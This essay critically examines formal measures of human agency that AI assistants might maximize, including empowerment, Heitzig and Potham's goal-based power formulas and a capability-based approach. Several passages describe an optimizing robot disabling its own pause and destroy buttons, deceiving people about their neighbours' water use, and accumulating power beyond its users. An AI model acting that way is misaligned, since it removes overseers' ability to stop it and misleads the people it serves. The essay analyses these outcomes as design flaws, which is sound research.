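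A person can ask for a script without losing her freedom. Someone who finds condolence letters difficult may be glad of a script and mean every word of it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others can be harmless. They had only single conversations to study, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that users had actually acted against their values in just 0.018 percent of conversations, though people who regret a message often won't come back to say so.

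The ratings users gave are more worrying. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. People seem to like being told what to do until they see how it turns out, so a developer who trains a model on immediate approval may be rewarding it for making users' decisions for them.

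Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested the models' behaviour more directly in *HumanAgencyBench*. They had a language model write 3,000 requests covering six kinds of behaviour they think support people's agency, sent these to 25 models, and had another model grade the answers. When a request left out crucial information, the models scored 24 percent on average for asking about it. The four newest scored between 62 and 81 percent, so this behaviour seems to have improved quickly.

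The researchers also had simulated users ask the models to make major decisions for them, such as whether to leave a job. The models averaged 39 percent for leaving the decision to the user, with Anthropic's models at 60 percent and xAI's at 18 percent. A typical answer expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

A low score here is not clearly a failing. A user who asks for a recommendation has made a decision of her own, and a model overrides it by refusing. The simulated users also gave reasons why the model should decide, such as stress, which made refusal harder. Because the test used single exchanges with simulated users, it shows how models respond to such requests but not whether people lose the habit of deciding.

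Later models have not clearly solved the problem. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports relatively low scores for preserving users' autonomy when giving information and for not intruding on their planning. It warns that an assistant can complete a task while displacing the reasoning the user was supposed to do.

An assistant trained on options might do better in some of these cases. If it wrote letters the way the assistant built by Ellis and colleagues writes code, it might supply the predictable greeting and thanks, then stop before the sentence that says whether the relationship is over. But nobody has tested this, and the method depends on which text is hard for a language model to predict. If most people in the user's position would end the relationship, the assistant might write that sentence too.

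## What an option measure misses about goals and well-being

A letter writer may have to decide whether a relationship is over and whether to begin with "Dear" or "Hello". If we describe the state only by the words on the page, and each decision is an even choice between two continuations, each carries one bit. The decision about the relationship matters more because of what she is trying to achieve and how her life will go afterwards. Agency freedom concerns the first of these and well-being freedom the second, but an option measure contains no information about either.

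### States that a designer distinguishes

An option measure can only count goals that can be expressed in the designer's description of the world. Suppose a household robot records where a woman is, which doors are open and which lamps are on. She may most want to reconcile with her brother, but if the record has no entry for that, a reconciliation would not raise her score, and helping her reach the telephone to call him would count the same as helping her reach a cupboard.

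Adding an entry doesn't give it the right weight. Suppose the nurse's testimony would raise the chance of a pesticide ban from 40 percent to 60 percent, a very large effect for one witness. The mutual information between her decision to testify and the result is at most 0.03 bits. Control over a lamp counts more than thirty times as much, however little she cares about it.

### Goals that close options

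Suppose a carpenter has planks that she could make into any of eight pieces of furniture, so the planks give her three bits of options. After her first cuts she can make only four of the eight, which leaves two bits, and when she has finished a table she has none. An assistant rewarded at every step for her options would earn more the longer she put off the first cut, so it would gain by distracting her.

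The table may also give her new options, such as selling it or seating guests at it. A medical degree rules out years of travel but makes many kinds of work possible. A measure with a long enough horizon would count these later options, so it would be biased only against projects whose result matters more than anything the result makes possible. A son who scatters his father's ashes at sea, as he promised, can do nothing more with them, and he would think it absurd to count this against the plan.

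Promises cause a further problem for an option measure. A woman who has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital can still physically go elsewhere. If the designer records whether she keeps her word, the measure counts breaking it as one more result she can bring about, with the same weight as keeping it.

People also deliberately limit their own options. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, describe someone who knows that when drunk, he sends messages he later regrets, so he installs software beforehand to stop himself. He has fewer options that evening, as he intended. An assistant that considered only his options for the evening would have a reason to remove the software.

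### Results that a person cannot influence

Suppose a woman wants a war to end in a country she has never visited, and nothing she does will affect whether it ends. Her actions carry no information about the result, so peace would add nothing to her score on an option measure.

A defender of the measure can answer that the end of the war would make her luckier but not freer. This is close to Keleher's view of the chocolate cake that Bailey bakes by mistake. It seems right about agency freedom, but it is less convincing as a reason for a helper to ignore her goal. Suppose an assistant can clear her path in two ways, one of which would destroy a colony of nesting birds she has spent years protecting. If nothing she could do within the horizon would affect the birds, her score is the same either way, and the assistant has no reason to spare them.

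### Many options and a bad life

A woman who is friendless and in constant pain but can reach 32 places in a day scores five bits on an option measure, while a woman who is healthy and close to her family but can reach only four places scores two. The scores may accurately reflect how many places each woman can go, but they would be a very poor guide to which of them needs help.

Adding pain to the state description helps less than one might expect. If the first woman's pain is constant whatever she does, recording it doesn't change her score. Neither does curing it permanently, unless the pain was preventing her from doing things. A device that let her turn the pain on and off would add one bit to her score, but it would also add one bit to the score of the healthy woman, who had no pain to turn off.

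The measure works better for suffering that limits what people can do. Hunger, paralysis and imprisonment all reduce a person's options, so an option-maximizing assistant has a reason to relieve them. But on this measure, health and food are valuable only because they lead to more options, whereas most people also want to be free from pain for its own sake.

### Whether refusing to judge ends shows respect

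One could defend the option measure by arguing that a machine should not decide which goals are worth having. If it ranked people's goals by its own standards, it might neglect a religious vow or an eccentric hobby. Heitzig and Potham add practical reasons for not guessing goals: people's goals change, the same behaviour can fit different goals, and any prediction is uncertain.

These are good reasons against a machine that overrules people, but a machine can take notice of someone's ends without judging them. If a stranger asks the way to the station, we don't show her more respect by describing every road out of town. A designer who treats all recorded states alike has also chosen to weight them equally, which probably matches nobody's values.

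London and Heidari argue that respect for a person includes not restricting her ability to live by her own considered plans. In their example, two friends are talking on a subway platform, and one is so absorbed that she steps onto a downtown train. Her friend knows she wants to go uptown, so he pulls her off. This briefly limits what she can do and overrides what she appears to be choosing. London and Heidari think it is justified because he knows what she would choose if she noticed her mistake, he has no time to tell her, and any harm he does her is proportionate to the benefit.

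A machine with no information about her destination would have no reason to pull her off the train. That may be good, because London and Heidari expect people who interfere to often misjudge others' values. Ignorance is therefore a good reason for an assistant to avoid overriding people, but it doesn't justify ignoring a goal someone has plainly stated.

### Power as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, set out the first version of their measure, which is based on the goals a person might have. In 2026, Heitzig and Potham revised the formulas and derived most of their form from axioms. The revised calculation has five steps:

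1. **Goal attainment.** A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which the pesticide is banned. The person's capability *C* for a goal is 1 if she has attained it and 0 if the process ends without it. Otherwise *C*(*s*) = *γₕ* × E[*C*(*s′*)], where *s′* is the next state and E is the average over what might happen if she pursued that goal.
2. **Individual power.** *I* = log₂ Σ *C^ζ*, where the sum runs over all her possible goals.
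3. **Power across people.** *P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*), where the sum runs over people.
4. **Long-term power.** *L* = −log₂ E[(Σ *γᵣᵗ* 2^(−*ηPₜ*))^*ρ*], where the sum runs over the present and all later times *t*.
5. **The robot's choice.** The robot picks an action with a probability proportional to 2^(*βᵣQ*), where *Q* summarizes the long-term power that may follow from the action.

The designers of a robot have to set seven parameters:

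| Parameter | Permitted values | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| *γₕ* | Between 0 and 1 | Gives more weight to goals that take a long time to attain |
| *ζ* | Above 1 | Gives more weight to goals that a person can attain reliably |
| *ξ* | Above 0 | Protects the people with least power more strongly |
| *η* | Above 0 | Favours power that stays steady over time |
| *γᵣ* | Between 0 and 1 | Gives more weight to people's power in the distant future |
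| *ρ* | Above 0 | Favours reducing uncertainty about future power |
| *βᵣ* | Above 0 | Makes the robot choose the highest-scoring action more consistently |

Heitzig and Potham keep *βᵣ* finite so that the robot doesn't maximize too hard, because their formulas will almost certainly miss some aspects of power. With their suggested *ζ* of 2, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain still has one bit, but someone with four possible goals and an even chance of attaining whichever she pursues has log₂ (4 × ¼), or zero bits.

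The measure gives the nurse's testimony much more weight than empowerment does. Suppose she might have either of two goals, the ban's passing or its failing, and ignore delays. If she can't testify, the ban has a 40 percent chance of passing, regardless of what she wants, and her power over it is log₂ (0.4² + 0.6²), or −0.94 bits. If she can testify, she has a 60 percent chance of getting whichever result she wants, since she can stay silent if she wants the ban to fail. Her power is then log₂ (0.6² + 0.6²), or −0.47 bits. The opportunity to testify adds 0.47 bits, compared with 0.03 under empowerment.

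But because scores can be negative, the nurse can score higher with no influence over the ban than with some. If the robot made certain that the ban would fail, her power over it would be log₂ (0² + 1²), or zero bits, compared with −0.47 bits when she can influence the vote. A robot following the formula would therefore do better to fix the result, in either direction, than to let her testify. Her other goals don't change this, because one of the axioms requires power over independent matters to add up. The order reverses only if *ζ* is below about 1.36. Heitzig and Potham raise *ζ* to reward reliability, but here that favors a certain outcome over the nurse's influence.

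### Dividing power between people

Yang and colleagues tried to protect a bystander by adding the bystander's influence to the user's with equal weight. Heitzig and Potham's third formula gives a gain more weight when it goes to someone with less power.

Suppose two people have one bit each and *ξ* is 1. Each contributes ½ to the sum, so *P* is −log₂ 1, or zero. If one of them loses her only choice, her contribution rises to 1. The sum then exceeds 1 however much the other person gains, so *P* falls below zero. In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham relate this to the idea that everyone has some minimal individual rights.

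Smaller losses are easier to make up. By the same paper's calculation, when everyone has many options and *ξ* is 1, making up for taking one option from a person requires giving at least two to someone with equally many, or at least five to someone with twice as many.

A person's last choice is much less protected when many other people stand to gain from its loss. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove that the protection holds against gains to up to 2^*ξ* − 1 other people who have one bit each, which is only one person when *ξ* is 1. At that setting, taking someone's last choice would count as an improvement under the formula if two other people each went from two options to five. To protect her against gains to a million others, a designer would need to set *ξ* at about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality might seem extreme, but in a city it would be fairly mild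 unless *ξ* was large.

They also find that their robot will generally divide resources equally between two people who turn them into power at the same rate, unless each extra unit adds sharply more power than the last. People's rates often differ, as the two bicycle owners' do. Suppose one person gets one bit of power from each unit of money and the other gets half a bit. If *ξ* is 1 and there are ten units to share, the best division gives four to the first and six to the second, leaving them with four bits and three bits. This partly answers Sen's objection that equal means can leave people unequally free. With fewer than four units to share, however, the second person would get less money than the first.

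### How a robot would behave under these formulas

Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to limit the options it offers, because people make more mistakes with longer menus. The best menu has about (*e*^*βₕ* − 1)/(*ζ* − 1) options, where *βₕ* measures how strongly a person favours the option that suits her goal. If *βₕ* and *ζ* are both 2, that is about six options.

This would spare Keleher from considering most of her 64 postal routes, but only because she might pick the wrong one. If she never made mistakes, the robot would have no reason to shorten the list, however much she disliked choosing. If she did make mistakes, she would pick what she wanted from a menu of six only about 60 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent if the robot offered two options and one of them was right. Six still scores higher under the formula because the robot doesn't know which two to offer.

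Heitzig and Potham's measure accommodates goals that close options better than empowerment does. They expect the robot to delay an irreversible action, since the person can change her mind in the meantime, but eventually to obey, because otherwise she could never attain the goal. The son could therefore scatter his father's ashes, perhaps after confirming that he was sure.

How many times the robot asks for confirmation depends on small details of the model. The 2026 robot asks once in an example where the 2025 robot asks twice. The later calculation also discounts the time taken by the final, successful round of questions. Such a detail can change what the robot does, so we should be cautious about predicting its behaviour from the general idea.

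If the robot could give a person the means to harm herself, it would compare her immediate gain in power with the power she might later lose. It would provide the means only if it thought she would probably not harm herself. It would be even less willing to provide the means to harm others, because of its aversion to inequality. In both cases harm means lost power, so a habit that made someone miserable without limiting what she could do would not count as harm.

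Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small simulated grid. A person stood behind a locked door she couldn't open, and the robot treated every open square as a place she might want to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of her way. It did so without knowing which square she was trying to reach, though earlier option-maximizing assistants had also learned to clear paths. Since the test involved only one person and every goal was a place, it couldn't show whether the robot would share power fairly among people or recognize that some goals matter more than others.

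Heitzig and Potham list several effects they call "maybe less desirable". Apart from disabling its pause and destroy buttons, the robot might move power from one person to another, or from one time to another. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for example by making scientific discoveries that only it can understand. As with the buttons, Heitzig and Potham doubt whether these effects are undesirable when total human power increases.

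Heitzig and Potham expect that the robot might also deceive people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. In a drought, for example, it might tell each household that its neighbours were saving more water than they were. Everyone might end up with more water, but they would have based their decisions on a lie. This is hard to reconcile with Sen's description of an agent as someone who judges as well as acts. Heitzig and Potham suggest a separate penalty for false beliefs, which would help, but it is needed because the power measure itself gives the robot a reason to lie.

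### How close goal-based power comes to agency freedom

Heitzig and Potham's measure is closer to agency freedom than a count of states is. A person's goal can concern farm workers as well as their own comfort, and the calculation accounts for habits and mistakes that keep people from getting what they want.

But one of the 2026 axioms, which Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, makes a person's power depend on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are. The law on sponsoring refugees would therefore add equally to the power of the woman who has long wanted to sponsor someone and the neighbour who has no wish to, though only the woman gains much agency freedom. Neutrality has the same effect on goals as Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom has on options, so the same objection applies.

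The measure also depends on which possible goals the designer lists. Heitzig and Potham recognize that some goals may come in many more versions than others. A hundred ways to decorate a room could then outweigh the single goal of being reconciled with one's brother. They suggest avoiding a separate list by making every state a goal, but this again means counting the states the designer chose to distinguish.

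They also mention that a robot could estimate people's actual goals and weight each possible goal by how likely a person is to have it. The woman who wants to sponsor refugees would then gain more from the law than her neighbour. This would bring the measure much closer to agency freedom, but the robot could again guess wrongly. It would also need to learn how much each goal mattered to her, not just how likely she was to have it.

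The formulas don't measure well-being separately. Being well and being ill are both possible goals, and the ability to attain either counts equally. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham described the ability to pursue diverse goals as essential for well-being. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that people with more power have better lives, and the woman who is in pain but can go to 32 places is a counterexample.

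### Assistance based on the capability approach

London and Heidari build well-being into their model from the start. In Sen's notation, which they extend, a person's functionings are *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*), where *x* is her resources, *s* is the conditions of her society, *c* is her own characteristics, and *f* is the way she uses what she has. Her freedom, *Q*, which Sen calls her capability, is the set of all combinations of functionings she can achieve.

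They deny that adding to *Q* is enough to help someone in a way that matters. A smart speaker that plays music without a phone lets its owner do something new, but for many people this will not make life go noticeably better. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit. They recognize two kinds of meaningful benefit:

- An improvement in the basic capabilities to which everyone is entitled. They use Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health and affiliation with others, and suppose a minimum level for each.
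- An improvement in the best life plans open to a person, as judged by her own informed and considered values. They put different life goals on separate scales, so a gain in her career need not make up for a loss in her family life.

Heitzig and Potham chose not to follow this approach because a machine would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it, and because fundamental capabilities are hard to list. These are real obstacles for an engineer, but the approach gives much better answers where counting options fails. Relieving severe pain can be a meaningful benefit even if it doesn't let the patient go anywhere new, and so can finishing a table if woodwork is part of the carpenter's plan.

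London and Heidari also propose two conditions that any permissible interaction must meet. It must not take away a person's ability to reach the basic minimums. For each of the best plans previously open to her, it must also leave her a plan at least as good by her own values. An assistant that locks a writer's study to open two other rooms would increase her empowerment, but it would violate the second condition if she can write only in the study.

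London and Heidari's formula for improving basic capabilities needs correcting. It requires an option available after a change to be better than one that already met every minimum before it. A person who couldn't meet every minimum had no such option, so the formula doesn't count lifting her above them, which London and Heidari regard as the most important benefit. The formula can also count a change that does nothing, if she already had two acceptable options and one was better than the other. The intention is clear enough, and a corrected formula could compare the new options with the best she had before and count any change that lifts her from below the minimum.

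A deeper problem is that London and Heidari's second condition protects only a person's best plans. If Jill's best plan is to become an engineer and nothing else rivals it, closing teaching and law to her would satisfy both conditions as long as she stayed above the minimums. London and Heidari could object if society closed these professions only to women, because they count being treated as an equal among the basic entitlements, but that objection would not apply if society closed them to everyone. They present the conditions as necessary and not sufficient, so they need not approve of closing these professions to Jill. Still, a test based on her best plan overlooks the loss of her other options, much as standard consumer theory does.

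They also nearly merge well-being with agency by treating a person's well-being as the success of her life plan. If the nurse's plan centres on protecting farm workers, testifying might be the best thing she can do by her own values. Her bad back would count separately only if health were one of her life goals or the pain took her below a minimum. Sen's distinction lets us say more simply that she achieved what she wanted most and was worse off for it.

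London and Heidari do not intend anyone to automate their tests at present, and they leave open how to rank the claims of different people. A designer could still use the tests to decide what to find out before building a system. In one of their examples, a family member installs a monitoring system in an older person's home to keep her safe. If the older person cares more about privacy than safety, the system serves her relative's idea of her good rather than her own. She might be able to reach just as many rooms with the system as without it, so the designer would need to ask her which she values more instead of relying on a count of her options.
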